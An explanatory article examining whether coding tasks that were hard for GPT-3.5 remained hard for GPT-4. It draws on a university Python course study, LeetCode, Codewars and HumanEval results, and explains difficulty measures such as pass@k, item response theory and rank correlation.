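# Whether coding tasks that were hard for GPT-3.5 stayed hard for GPT-4, and what shared difficulty says about the models' limits

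## The two models, the coding tasks and the meaning of difficulty

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released by the American company OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, are large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Both can turn a description in English into working computer code, and GPT-4 was clearly better at it. A new model could do better on average by succeeding at the tasks its predecessor found hardest, or by improving on all tasks while the same ones remain hardest. In *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the same tasks remained hardest in a university Python course, and inferred that the two models do not work in fundamentally different ways.

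Measuring whether the tasks that were hard for GPT-3.5 were also hard for GPT-4 is much easier than explaining why. Both depend on what "hard" means, and people use the word for several measurements that often give different results.

### The models and their versions

GPT-3.5 is a family of models. Savelka and colleagues used text-davinci-003, which continues whatever text it receives. OpenAI built it on text-davinci-002, which it had built on code-davinci-002, a model for completing code. Studies also often use gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI tuned for conversation. According to OpenAI's July 2023 post *GPT-4 API general availability*, outside developers got gpt-3.5-turbo in March of that year, the same month GPT-4 came out.

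The version of GPT-3.5 matters for any comparison with GPT-4. Text-davinci-003 is a text-completion model and GPT-4 is a chat model, so each is prompted differently. The older model also has about half the token limit, with 4,097 tokens for question and answer together, compared with 8,192 for the standard GPT-4 (a token is roughly a word). A long exercise that fits within GPT-4's limit may not fit within text-davinci-003's.

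OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard neural network design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in public and licensed text, then adjusted it using human feedback. The company withheld the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used to train it and the make-up of the training data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore have to judge whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 work alike mostly from what the models produce.

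The great majority of GPT-4's initial training data ends in September 2021, and OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists a cutoff of 1 September 2021 for that model. The two models may well have trained on much the same text, although similar cutoffs don't prove it. If they did, that would be a fairly mundane reason for them to have the same gaps.

OpenAI has shut down both models. It withdrew text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, and its *Deprecations* page lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. By November 2026, OpenAI's *All models* page listed GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 under "Shut down" and GPT-5 as deprecated, with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top. Researchers can no longer send new questions to the old models through OpenAI's service, so the evidence is the published scores and saved outputs. GPT-4's failures in 2023 also don't show, on their own, what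 a model of late 2026 fails at.

### How a program gets its grade

Comparing a program with a reference solution is a poor way to grade it, because many different programs can do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did, on a standard measure of textual similarity. They graded programs by running them instead. Each task comes with a set of unit tests, small checks that feed the program an input and compare its output with the right one. The model doesn't see the tests, although the instructions may show an example or two. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

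Three collections of tasks dominate the comparisons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

- HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues created, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.
- LeetCode is a practice site for job-interview problems, which it labels easy, medium or hard.
- Codeforces is a contest site where programmers solve problems against the clock and earn a rating.

Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand to limit contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes a test problem or its solution.

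Hidden tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval to create HumanEval+, and graded a range of models on both. Almost every score fell on HumanEval+, even though the tasks were the same, so some of HumanEval's apparent ease came from tests that let wrong programs through.

University courses tend to use an autograder, a program that marks students' submissions and often gives partial credit. The one in the course that Savelka and colleagues studied awards points for each requirement a submission meets, generates new test cases every time, and returns written feedback for another try. These points differ from a pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a task that pass all its tests. A model can earn half the points on every attempt by meeting half the requirements,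 yet have a pass rate of zero because it never completes the task.

Averaged over a benchmark, the pass rate for single attempts goes by the name pass@1. The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per task, counted the c correct ones, and computed for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all such picks that contain no correct program. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain pass rate.

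Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and therefore how much its attempts at a task differ. At temperature 0, a model gives its most likely answer, and asking again produces nearly the same one. Savelka and colleagues chose 0 so that others could reproduce their results. This makes the results less detailed, because a task that the model would get right on 45% of varied attempts and one that it would get right on 1% can both be recorded simply as failures.

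### Three meanings of "hard"

The most familiar kind of difficulty is a human label, such as LeetCode's "hard" or an examiner's estimate. Labels can also come from results. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) computed a numerical difficulty for Codeforces problems from contestants' ratings and their successes and failures, using Glicko-2, a refinement of the Elo system that ranks chess players.

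Human difficulty labels describe well what people find hard, but whether they also describe what models find hard has to be checked in each new case. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) examined 360 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult undergraduate mathematics competition. Expert difficulty ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with human contestants' scores, but no such relation appeared between the ratings and the accuracy of the six language models tested. All the problems came from three adjacent levels near the top of the difficulty scale. Such a narrow range weakens any correlation, but the ratings still correlated strongly with human scores on the same problems.

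A particular model's failure rate is a more direct measure. Here "task difficulty" means how likely a given model is to fail a task under stated conditions. Chen and colleagues measured the chance that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, would solve each of three HumanEval problems in one attempt. The chance was 0.9 for adding 1 to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for writing a function that undoes a given scrambling of text in groups of three characters. A competent programmer could solve any of these quickly, yet Codex's failure rates ranged from 10% to 99.5%.

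OpenAI used difficulty in this sense when it forecast GPT-4's HumanEval results before training had finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them.

A failure rate belongs to one model. To speak of a task's difficulty for models in general, researchers borrow item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a hidden value for each task from the results of many test-takers. Its common two-parameter form is

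P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

P(correct) is the chance that a given model passes a given task, and exp is the exponential function. θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. When θ equals b, the chance of passing is one half. The task's discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises as ability passes b. Nobody observes these three values directly, so a computer searches for the ones that make the actual table of passes and failures most probable.

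Suppose a weaker model has θ = 0, a stronger one has θ = 2, and three tasks all have a = 1. On the middle task, with b = 1, the weaker model's chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 27%, and the stronger model's is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%.

| Task | Difficulty b | Weaker model (θ = 0) | Stronger model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 73% | 95% |
| Middle | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Hard | 3 | 5% | 27% |

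The order of the tasks is the same in both columns, and would be for any value of θ, because all tasks are assumed to share one value of a. Ding and colleagues found that models with this restriction worked best on the data they analysed this way, which did not include the programming problems. Anyone who fits the restricted formula has assumed a stable order, so they can't present it as a finding.

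If a varies between tasks, the order of difficulty can differ between models. For example, if one task has a = 0.5 and b = 1, and another has a = 2 and b = 1.5, the weaker model passes the first 38% of the time and the second only 5%. The stronger model passes them 62% and 73% of the time, so the second task is easier for it despite having the higher b.

Reversals also happen with real models, and sometimes the weaker model does better outright. *TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and four small open coding models on the same tasks. One task was to write a function that keeps only the integers in a list. GPT-3.5, the most able of the five overall, failed it several times, while Code Llama, the least able, did better. The main difference was that GPT-3.5 tended to use a Python check that also accepts True and False as integers, while Code Llama used one that doesn't.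 On another task, adding a course to a classroom's list, GPT-3.5 included an unrequested check for timetable conflicts.

### Same task, different conditions

The difficulty of a task depends heavily on its wording, and Tambon and colleagues set out to separate the two. They had GPT-4 write 18 prompts for each task, with six phrasings at each of three levels of detail, from a bare description to something close to step-by-step instructions. Two of the researchers checked that the prompts kept the task's meaning. Each model then attempted every prompt five times at temperature 0.8, producing 90 programs per task. The tasks were the 164 in HumanEval+ and 200 from ClassEval, a benchmark in which the model fills in one part of a larger piece of code. The researchers estimated each task's difficulty from the share of correct programs, using a variant of the formula above that accepts fractions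 and puts difficulty between 0 and 1.

Two tasks show how far a single prompt can mislead about difficulty. One asks for a function that writes a database query selecting people within an age range. All five models got it right with the benchmark's original prompt, which included an example of the finished query that more or less gave the answer away. The new prompts left the example out, and the task's difficulty over the 18 prompts was 0.75. The other task asks for a function that checks whether a list is in order. All five models failed the original version, apparently because of a clause about "more than 1 duplicate of the same number". Reworded to say that no number may appear "more than twice", the task was among the easiest in the benchmark, with a difficulty of 0.17.

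Tambon and colleagues removed the examples from all prompts to make the tasks comparable, though people often include examples when they ask a model for code. A difficulty of 0.75 is an average over the prompts they chose, so a different set would give a different number. They also didn't test GPT-4, because it had written the prompts, so their results don't directly show whether the tasks that were hard for GPT-3.5 were also hard for GPT-4.

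In the same experiment, paid developers estimated how long 120 of the tasks would take them. Their estimates agreed only weakly with the models' difficulties. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.21 for HumanEval+ and 0.14 for ClassEval. For example, one function had to replace spaces with underscores, and any run of more than two spaces with a single dash. The developers typically estimated five minutes for it, but its difficulty for the models was 0.96 because they kept mixing up the two rules. Timing people as they worked would have been better, but several participants in a pilot broke the rules by having a language model do the work, so the researchers settled for estimates.

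How hard a task is for a given model also depends on the tools the model can use. One exercise in the Python course required students to create, rename and move files. Savelka and colleagues did not attempt it with either model because their set-up had no way to carry out those actions.

A task's measured difficulty also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Chen and colleagues reported that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. OpenAI allowed its models ten attempts per problem when it estimated their Codeforces ratings. Ten independent attempts give an 84% chance of at least one success on a task with a pass rate of 0.17, and about 5% on a task with a pass rate of 0.005. Extra attempts make both tasks easier but cannot change their order, because the task with the higher pass rate always has the higher chance of success. New wording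 can change the order, as it did for the database query and the ordered list. A comparison of task order between two models is therefore fairly robust to changes in the number of attempts, but much less so to changes in the prompts.

### Carry-over and chance overlap

The pattern in the Python course can now be described more exactly as carry-over, the tendency of tasks that are relatively hard for an earlier model to be relatively hard for its successor, whatever the successor's overall score. Carry-over concerns the order of the tasks by difficulty, so a successor can solve most of its predecessor's hard tasks without changing that order. In the table above, carry-over is complete even though the stronger model usually passes the middle task and the weaker model usually fails it.

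The order of difficulty can persist even when the results barely show it. A model with θ = 6 would pass the same three tasks 99.9%, 99.3% and 95% of the time. With one attempt at each, it would probably pass all three, and the result would not show which was hardest. Once a benchmark becomes easy for new models, their results no longer show whether the order carried over from older models, so the lack of a visible order should not count as evidence that it has gone.

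A shared failure is a task that both models fail, for whatever reason. Some shared failures will happen by chance. Suppose an earlier model fails 50 of 100 tasks and a later one fails 30. If the failures were independent, both models would fail about 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of the tasks, or 15 of them. This product of the two failure rates is the chance overlap. If the models share 27 failures, chance alone is a poor explanation for the overlap.

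Two models can fail together more often than the chance overlap just because some tasks are longer or have vaguer instructions, even if the models don't resemble each other in any deeper way. On the three tasks in the table, the weaker model fails 65% of the time on average and the stronger one 35%, which gives a chance overlap of 23%. If the two models failed independently on each task taken separately, they would still both fail 30% of the time, because the hard task is hard for both.

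Did coding tasks that were hard for GPT-3.5 stay hard for GPT-4 in general, or only in one course? If they did stay hard, was it because of the models, the tasks or the test conditions?

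## The programming-course study that reported the pattern

The claim that the same tasks stayed hard for GPT-4 is based on eight programming projects in Practical Programming with Python, an online course that covers topics from variables to data analysis. In June 2023, Savelka and colleagues reported how text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 did on these projects. Their group at Carnegie Mellon University runs the course with colleges across the United States. The study also covered 530 quiz questions, but the claim is not about those.

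### How the models took the course

Each project is worth 95 points and often takes a student several days. It comes with a realistic scenario and code files with gaps to fill in. Each project has two to six tasks, and the course has 32 tasks in total.

Savelka and colleagues gave both models the students' instructions and starter files one task at a time, but in different prompt formats. Text-davinci-003 received a single text to continue, containing a solved toy exercise, the real task and a heading for the solution. GPT-4 received a system message that described it as a highly intelligent coding bot and told it not to explain its answers, followed by the task as a user message. The maximum answer length was 4,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 2,000 for text-davinci-003. The researchers did not try other prompts, and they regarded the scores as a lower bound on what the models could do.

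When a task was too long for the models' token limits, the researchers first reduced the space for the answer, then cut instructions that seemed unnecessary, and as a last resort split the task into pieces. They ended up with 69 pieces, so the models often worked on smaller units than a student would.

The autograder marked each program as if a student had written it. If the program earned less than full marks, the model received the written feedback and tried again. It kept trying, without human help, until it got full marks or returned the same program twice in a row.

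The June paper lists a temperature of 0 for all models, but that may be wrong for GPT-3.5's coding scores. They match, task by task, the scores the same team published in March in *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), so the team probably reused those results. The March run used a temperature of 0.7, which the team chose so that the model would change its program in response to feedback. The difference may not matter much, because the team also found that text-davinci-003 did about equally well on these tasks at other temperatures.

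Contamination is unlikely to explain the scores. The projects are not in any public dataset, so Savelka and colleagues were reasonably sure that neither model had seen them in training, although they could not check.

### Scores on the first submission

The table shows each model's points out of 95, first for its initial submissions and then after all the rounds of feedback.

| Project | GPT-3.5, first | GPT-4, first | GPT-3.5, final | GPT-4, final |
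|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Variables and functions | 91 | 95 | 91 | 95 |
| 2. Loops, conditions and text | 40 | 56 | 47 | 68 |
| 3. Lists and dictionaries | 68 | 95 | 80 | 95 |
| 4. Classes and objects | 84 | 93 | 84 | 95 |
| 5. Debugging, testing and packaging | 4 | 14 | 9 | 42 |
| 6. Files and databases | 80 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 7. Web pages and office documents | 20 | 53 | 43 | 75 |
| 8. Data analysis | 11 | 44 | 56 | 69 |
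| Total (out of 760) | 398 | 545 | 505 | 634 |

The June paper gives GPT-3.5's first total as 407, but the eight project scores add up to 398, which is 52.4% of the points, not the printed 53.6%. The March paper contains the same error. The error doesn't change the order of the projects.

On first submissions, projects 5, 8, 7 and 2 were the four lowest for both models, in that order. Savelka and colleagues pointed to these four projects but did not calculate how closely the two orders agree overall. One way to do so is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), which is 1 if two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, rank each model's scores from 1 for the lowest to 8 for the highest. GPT-4 has three full scores at the top, which share the average of ranks 6, 7 and 8. If x and y are a project's ranks for GPT-3.5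 and GPT-4, and 4.5 is the average rank, then

ρ = Σ(x − 4.5)(y − 4.5) / √(Σ(x − 4.5)² × Σ(y − 4.5)²) = 36 / √(42 × 40) ≈ 0.88.

Coincidence is a poor explanation for a correlation this high. If you shuffle GPT-4's scores among the projects at random, only 1 shuffle in 240 gives a correlation of 0.88 or more. But with only eight projects, the correlation can't be estimated precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98, and even that is approximate with so small a sample.

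The scores also provide almost no evidence about the order of difficulty within the easier half of the course. GPT-3.5's four best scores were spread out, at 91, 84, 80 and 68, but GPT-4 got 95, 93, 95 and 95 on the same projects, which left almost no room for differences in difficulty to show. Of the 36 in the numerator above, 32 comes from the split between the four projects that went well for both models and the four that went badly.

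GPT-4's largest gains in points were on projects 7 and 8, both among the hardest, where it scored 33 points more than GPT-3.5. But it recovered a much larger share of the points GPT-3.5 had lost on the four easier projects (55 of 57) than on the four harder ones (92 of 305).

### Task by task

A project's score adds together several tasks, and GPT-4's improvement varied greatly from one task to the next. Savelka and colleagues attempted 30 of the 32 tasks. When those 30 are ranked by the share of points each model earned on its first submission, the two models' rankings have a correlation of about 0.62, so difficulty clearly carried over from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but less than the project scores suggest. Of the eight tasks on which GPT-3.5 first scored zero, GPT-4 got full marks on three, part marks on three and zero on two.

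These are some of the tasks behind the averages:

| Task | Points available | GPT-3.5, first | GPT-4, first | GPT-3.5, final | GPT-4, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops and complex printing | 35 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Excel files | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Code style | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Data quality and statistics | 40 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Reading and writing files | 15 | 0 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
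| Public API | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Regular expressions | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Word files | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The first four tasks stayed hard. The Excel task was the hardest to improve on, since neither model gained a point from four more submissions. The next three tasks became solvable at the first try. A public API is a service that lets programs request data over the internet, and regular expressions are patterns for searching text. Projects that stayed hard overall include both tasks that stayed hard and tasks that became solvable. Project 2, for example, contains the loops and printing task, on which GPT-4 gained one point, and the task of reading and writing files, on which it went from zero to full marks.

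GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 only on Word files, scoring 0 out of 20 points where GPT-3.5 had scored 10. It earned all 20 after one round of feedback, so the problem was easy to fix.

This reversal doesn't show much, because each first score comes from one run. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, tested later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 829 coding problems and found that repeating a request at temperature 0 could still produce different code. A second run might have changed a few task scores, but it would be much less likely to make project 5 one of the easy ones.

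### What feedback changed

With feedback, GPT-3.5 rose to 505 of the 760 points (66.4%) and GPT-4 to 634 (83.4%). The same four projects remained the lowest for both models, though no longer in the same order. For example, GPT-4's scores on projects 7 and 8 rose above its score on project 2. The rank correlation between the two models' final scores was 0.86, almost the same as before.

The March paper gives two examples of how text-davinci-003 responded to feedback. In one, the model had to build a record of popular books and stored the number of pages as text. The feedback named the field and its correct type. The model fixed that field and also another with the same fault, which the feedback had not mentioned.

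In the other example, the program had to extract area codes from phone numbers but started reading one character too early. The feedback listed area codes that should not have been in the output and others that were missing. Moving the starting point by one character would have solved the problem, but the model changed the program to read from the beginning of the number, and the output was wrong again. Savelka and colleagues concluded in March that the model usually used feedback well when it directly identified the fault, and did much worse when it had to work out the fault from the difference between expected and actual output.

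Savelka and colleagues wrote in June 2023 that GPT-4's final score would almost certainly be enough for a student to pass, unless the course also required a minimum score on every project. This was newsworthy at the time, but by August 2026, Cullen (2026) reported in *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments* that AI could credibly complete most of the work that universities set for undergraduates.

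### Why the hard projects were hard

Both models scored lowest on Project 5 by a wide margin, partly because they could not do all of it. The project teaches debugging, restructuring code, testing and packaging. Savelka and colleagues did not attempt two of its six tasks, so both models automatically lost the 24 points those tasks were worth. One involved creating and moving files, and the other required typing commands to package a program for distribution.

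The other four tasks were possible but awkward. Students could use a debugger, which runs a program step by step, as well as tools that check code style and run tests. The models had none of these and received only the autograder's feedback, which often left out necessary information. In the testing task, for example, the feedback gave the percentage of the program's lines that the model's tests had covered, but students could also open the full report and see which lines the tests had missed. GPT-4 needed 34 resubmissions on this project to get from 14 points to 42.

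This was a limit of the set-up in 2023. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes coding agents that let a model read and write files, run commands and tests, and keep working until it reaches its goal.

Project 5 would probably still have been the hardest without the two impossible tasks. Of the remaining 71 points, GPT-3.5 earned 6% at first and GPT-4 earned 20%, which was still the lowest share for each model. The pattern also holds without project 5, since leaving it out lowers the rank correlation between the models' first scores only from 0.88 to 0.82.

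The models also had difficulty when material they needed was missing from the prompt. Some tasks involved a data file too large to include, so GPT-4 had to write the program from the instructions alone, and failed. When the researchers gave it some sample records and the expected output, it wrote a program that converted the data correctly. Savelka and colleagues noted that students would often not find such tasks particularly hard. A student can open the file, look at a few rows and work out how to process it.

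GPT-4 also struggled with exact formatting, even when the feedback identified the problem. When one style checker flagged lines of more than 100 characters, GPT-4 shortened them. A stricter checker set the limit at 79 characters, and GPT-4 could not get an 81-character line to fit because that required splitting a piece of text within the line. The stricter limit is a convention for readability. As Astral's *line-too-long (E501)* explains, it comes from PEP 8, the Python style guide, and a longer line runs just as well. In a different task, GPT-4 had to print a table and left out a space between a vertical bar and the number after it. It could not fix this even after the autograder flagged the error.

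How deeply the tasks went into a topic seems to have mattered more than how advanced the topic was. Savelka and colleagues had already made this point about GPT-3.5 in March. GPT-3.5 scored 84 on project 4, which covers classes and objects. These come later in the course than loops, but the project mostly involves their basic uses. The model scored 40 on project 2, which covers more elementary material but requires students to handle the fine details of loops and conditions and combine them into longer programs.

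The length of the instructions may also be part of the explanation. The March paper lists how many tokens of instructions each project needed, from about 5,000 for project 1 to more than 20,000 for project 5. The rank correlation between this length and the first score is −0.74 for GPT-3.5 and −0.83 for GPT-4, so both models tended to do worse on projects with longer instructions. However, both scored high on project 4, which had the third-longest instructions. With only eight projects, it is hard to separate the effect of length from everything else that makes a project demanding.

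It is less clear whether students find the same projects hard. Zhang, Burte and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts*, studied 199 students who took the course at five community colleges. The instructors and course writers considered project 2 the hardest of the early projects, which matches the models' scores.

Of the first three projects, students did best on project 2, supposedly the hardest, and worst on project 3, where GPT-4 got full marks at the first attempt. Nguyen, Bogart and colleagues, in *Examining the Trade-offs between Simplified and Realistic Coding Environments*, reported average final scores out of 100 from an early version of the course: 52 on project 1, 67 on project 2 and 40 on project 3. But these averages include many zeros from students who never submitted anything that worked, and they leave out some tasks from projects 2 and 3.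 They probably reflect how many students kept going as much as how hard each project was.

### What the authors concluded

The same four projects were the most challenging for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Savelka and colleagues concluded from this that the workings of the two models on coding tasks appeared "not fundamentally different", even though GPT-4 performed noticeably better. They did not define "workings", and the evidence they gave was the models' scores.

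Several earlier studies had described what OpenAI's previous models could and could not do in programming courses, and GPT-4's release had put those findings in doubt. Because the hard projects had remained hard for GPT-4, Savelka and colleagues concluded that the strengths and limitations in those studies still held "to a certain degree".

The researchers thought it quite likely that newer models would soon overcome the existing limitations, given how quickly models had improved over the previous few years, and they advised teachers against trying to write "GPT-proof" tests. For coding assignments, they saw more promise in tasks that rely on outside tools or on material beyond the written instructions, which had caused GPT-4 a lot of trouble in projects 5 and 8.

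## Whether the order of difficulty holds on LeetCode, Codeforces and HumanEval

Savelka and colleagues scored only eight projects, too few to show whether coding tasks in general stayed hard for GPT-4, but larger collections of problems give a clearer answer. On LeetCode in 2023, the problems GPT-4 failed overlapped with those GPT-3.5 had failed much more than chance would predict. Part of the overlap comes from problems that people also find hard. Part probably comes from training data, since both models had learned from text up to about September 2021 and did far worse on problems published later.

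### Scores by human difficulty label

OpenAI tested both models on 166 LeetCode problems for its GPT-4 technical report:

| LeetCode label | Problems | GPT-3.5 solved | GPT-4 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41 | 12 (29%) | 31 (76%) |
| Medium | 80 | 8 (10%) | 21 (26%) |
| Hard | 45 | 0 (0%) | 3 (7%) |

Both models did best on the easy problems and worst on the hard ones. GPT-4 also improved most on the easy problems, where the number unsolved fell from 29 to 10, but on the hard ones it fell only from 45 to 42.

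OpenAI also simulated ten recent Codeforces contests. GPT-3.5 earned an average rating of 260 and GPT-4 earned 392, both of which would rank in the bottom 5% of human contestants. The model solved no problems in about half of the simulations. A rating summarises whole contests, so it doesn't show which problems each model could solve.

Codewars, another practice site, has a wider range of difficulty. Its users rank each exercise, or kata, from 8 kyu (the easiest) to 1 kyu (the hardest). In *Evaluating GPT's Programming Capability through CodeWars' Katas*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023) gave both models three kata at each of the eight levels, using OpenAI's website. When a program failed any tests, they told the model which ones and let it try again.

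GPT-3.5 solved all three kata at 8 kyu, two out of three at every level from 7 to 4 kyu, and none of the nine harder ones. GPT-4 solved all 15 kata from 8 to 4 kyu and only one of the nine harder ones. Both models therefore began to fail most kata at about 3 kyu. One of the 3 kyu kata involved calculating the total area covered by a set of rectangles. Both models wrote programs that passed most of the simple tests but ran too slowly for the full set, and further feedback made the programs worse.

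The researchers suspected that the exceptions to this pattern were problems the models already knew. Above the boundary, GPT-4 solved only one kata, a 2 kyu problem about evaluating an arithmetic expression, and it did so at the first attempt. GPT-3.5 solved two well-known 4 kyu kata at the first attempt, yet repeatedly failed a 7 kyu kata about a simple method of managing computer memory. The kyu scale roughly indicated what GPT-3.5 would find hard but was a poor guide to individual kata.

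### Why a shared decline is weak evidence

Two models can both do worse on problems that people label harder without failing the same problems. Of the 80 medium problems OpenAI used, GPT-3.5 solved 8 and GPT-4 solved 21. The published totals are compatible with anywhere from 51 shared failures, if GPT-4 solved none of the 8 problems GPT-3.5 solved, to 59, if it solved all of them. If the two models' successes were independent, about 53 shared failures would be expected. On the easy problems, the models could have shared anywhere from 0 to 10 failures.

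The Codewars results cover each kata separately and seem to show strong agreement between the models. GPT-3.5 failed 13 of the 24 kata and GPT-4 failed 8. If these failures were independent, both models would be expected to fail about 4 of the same kata (13/24 × 8/24, or 18%). In fact, GPT-3.5 failed all 8 kata that GPT-4 failed.

But the kyu levels fully account for this overlap. GPT-4 solved every kata from 8 to 4 kyu, so the models shared no failures there. GPT-3.5 solved none from 3 to 1 kyu, so it necessarily failed every kata that GPT-4 failed. Only a level at which each model solved some kata and failed others could show whether they had trouble with the same ones, and the study has no such level.

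Nearly any programmer would also do worse on problems that people rate as harder, because the ratings are meant to measure what people find hard. The shared decline is therefore as consistent with GPT-4 resembling a human beginner as with GPT-4 resembling GPT-3.5. Better evidence would show whether the two models succeed and fail on the same problems when people consider those problems equally hard.

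### The same 723 problems, one by one

The most useful comparison comes from Arefin, Heya and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the giant*. They gave ChatGPT 723 LeetCode problems, once using GPT-3.5 and once using GPT-4, and submitted each Python program to LeetCode's grader. They also separated problems that were online with their solutions before September 2021 from those that appeared later. The published percentages are consistent with 469 older and 254 newer problems.

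GPT-3.5 solved 52.88% of the older problems and GPT-4 solved 65.25%. On the newer problems, they solved 12.60% and 26.38%. Problems that GPT-3.5 solved and GPT-4 did not made up 7.13% of the older problems and 2.08% of the newer ones.

Arefin and colleagues did not report how often both models failed, but we can calculate it from these numbers. At least one model solved 65.25% + 7.13% = 72.38% of the older problems, so both failed on the other 27.62%. On the newer problems, both failed on 100% − (26.38% + 2.08%) = 71.54%.

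| | Older problems | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 failed | 47.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4 failed | 34.8% | 73.6% |
| Both would fail by chance | 16.4% | 64.3% |
| Both failed | 27.6% | 71.5% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the same problems more often than expected by chance, among both the older and the newer problems. GPT-4 failed 59% of the older problems that GPT-3.5 had failed and 13% of those GPT-3.5 had solved. For the newer problems, the figures are 82% and 17%.

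However, the published figures of 7.13% and 2.08% come from two Venn diagrams whose labels do not fit the rest of the results. In the diagram for older problems, the three regions add up to 52.59%, but the models' accuracies imply that 72.38% of the problems were solved by at least one model. For newer problems, the regions add up to 21.17% instead of 28.46%. Neither 7.13% of 469 nor 2.08% of 254 is a whole number of problems. The labels may be percentages of some larger total, but no single correction makes them match both models' accuracies exactly.

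The conclusion holds after the most obvious correction, which is to scale up the labels in each diagram until they match GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-3.5 alone then solved about 10% of the older problems and 3% of the newer ones. Both models failed about 25% and 71%, respectively, which is still well above chance. The exact size of the overlap is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the models tended to fail on the same problems.

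Human difficulty labels account for some of the overlap. Arefin and colleagues reported success rates separately for algorithms, data structures and text-handling problems. Combining the three gives these figures:

| Problems | Number | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, easy | 67 | 85% | 88% | 63% |
| Older, medium | 241 | 60% | 71% | 52% |
| Older, hard | 161 | 29% | 47% | 45% |
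| Newer, easy | 29 | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Newer, medium | 133 | 14% | 32% | 45% |
| Newer, hard | 92 | 2% | 7% | 40% |

If the two models failed independently within each LeetCode difficulty label, both would fail about 19% of the older problems and 66% of the newer ones, compared with 16% and 64% if the labels are ignored. In fact, both failed about 28% and 72%, or 25% and 71% after the correction. The labels therefore account for only about a quarter to a third of the overlap beyond chance. Among problems with the same label, GPT-4 still tended to fail the ones that GPT-3.5 failed. Neither OpenAI's scores nor the Codewars results could show this.

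Difficulty may carry over from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 more strongly than these figures suggest, because each model attempted each complete problem only once. Luck in either model's attempt may explain some of the cases where only GPT-3.5 solved the problem. Such chance results make two models look less alike than they would over many attempts.

People's success rates fell much less steeply than the models' as the labelled difficulty rose. On newer problems, the human rate fell from 60% on easy problems to 40% on hard ones, while GPT-4's fell from 66% to 7%. But the human rate is the share of submitted programs that LeetCode accepted, and people choose which problems to attempt. Beginners probably skip many of the hard ones, so the rate likely understates how much harder those problems are for a typical person.

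The study covered ten kinds of algorithm and data structure. On the older problems, both models did best on depth-first search, a way of exploring a network, and badly on dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions to smaller problems. The rank correlation between the two models' success rates across the ten topics is 0.84.

That is not much higher than the models' correlation with human success rates across the same topics, which is 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and 0.72 for GPT-4. Arefin and colleagues thought the topics differed mainly because some contained harder questions, which would affect people and models alike.

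On the newer problems, the correlation between the two models' topic scores is about zero. This is only weak evidence against difficulty having carried over from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 solved only 32 of the newer problems and one of the ten topics had just five newer problems. The results for individual problems are much better evidence, and they show an overlap.

### Forecasting GPT-4's HumanEval results

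OpenAI reported overall HumanEval scores of 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4, but these don't show whether the two models failed the same problems. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's results is more informative because it tested whether smaller models' results could predict a larger model's. The smaller models were trained internally with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. GPT-3.5 was not one of them, so the forecast is evidence about whether difficulty carries over between OpenAI's models in general, not between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 specifically.

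OpenAI found that the smaller models' results approximately followed a power law:

−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = α × C^(−k).

C is the computing power used to train a model, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI estimated from the smaller models. E_P means the average over a set of problems P. The logarithm of a pass rate is 0 if the model always succeeds and becomes more negative as success gets rarer. The minus sign makes the average positive, and it shrinks towards 0 as models improve.

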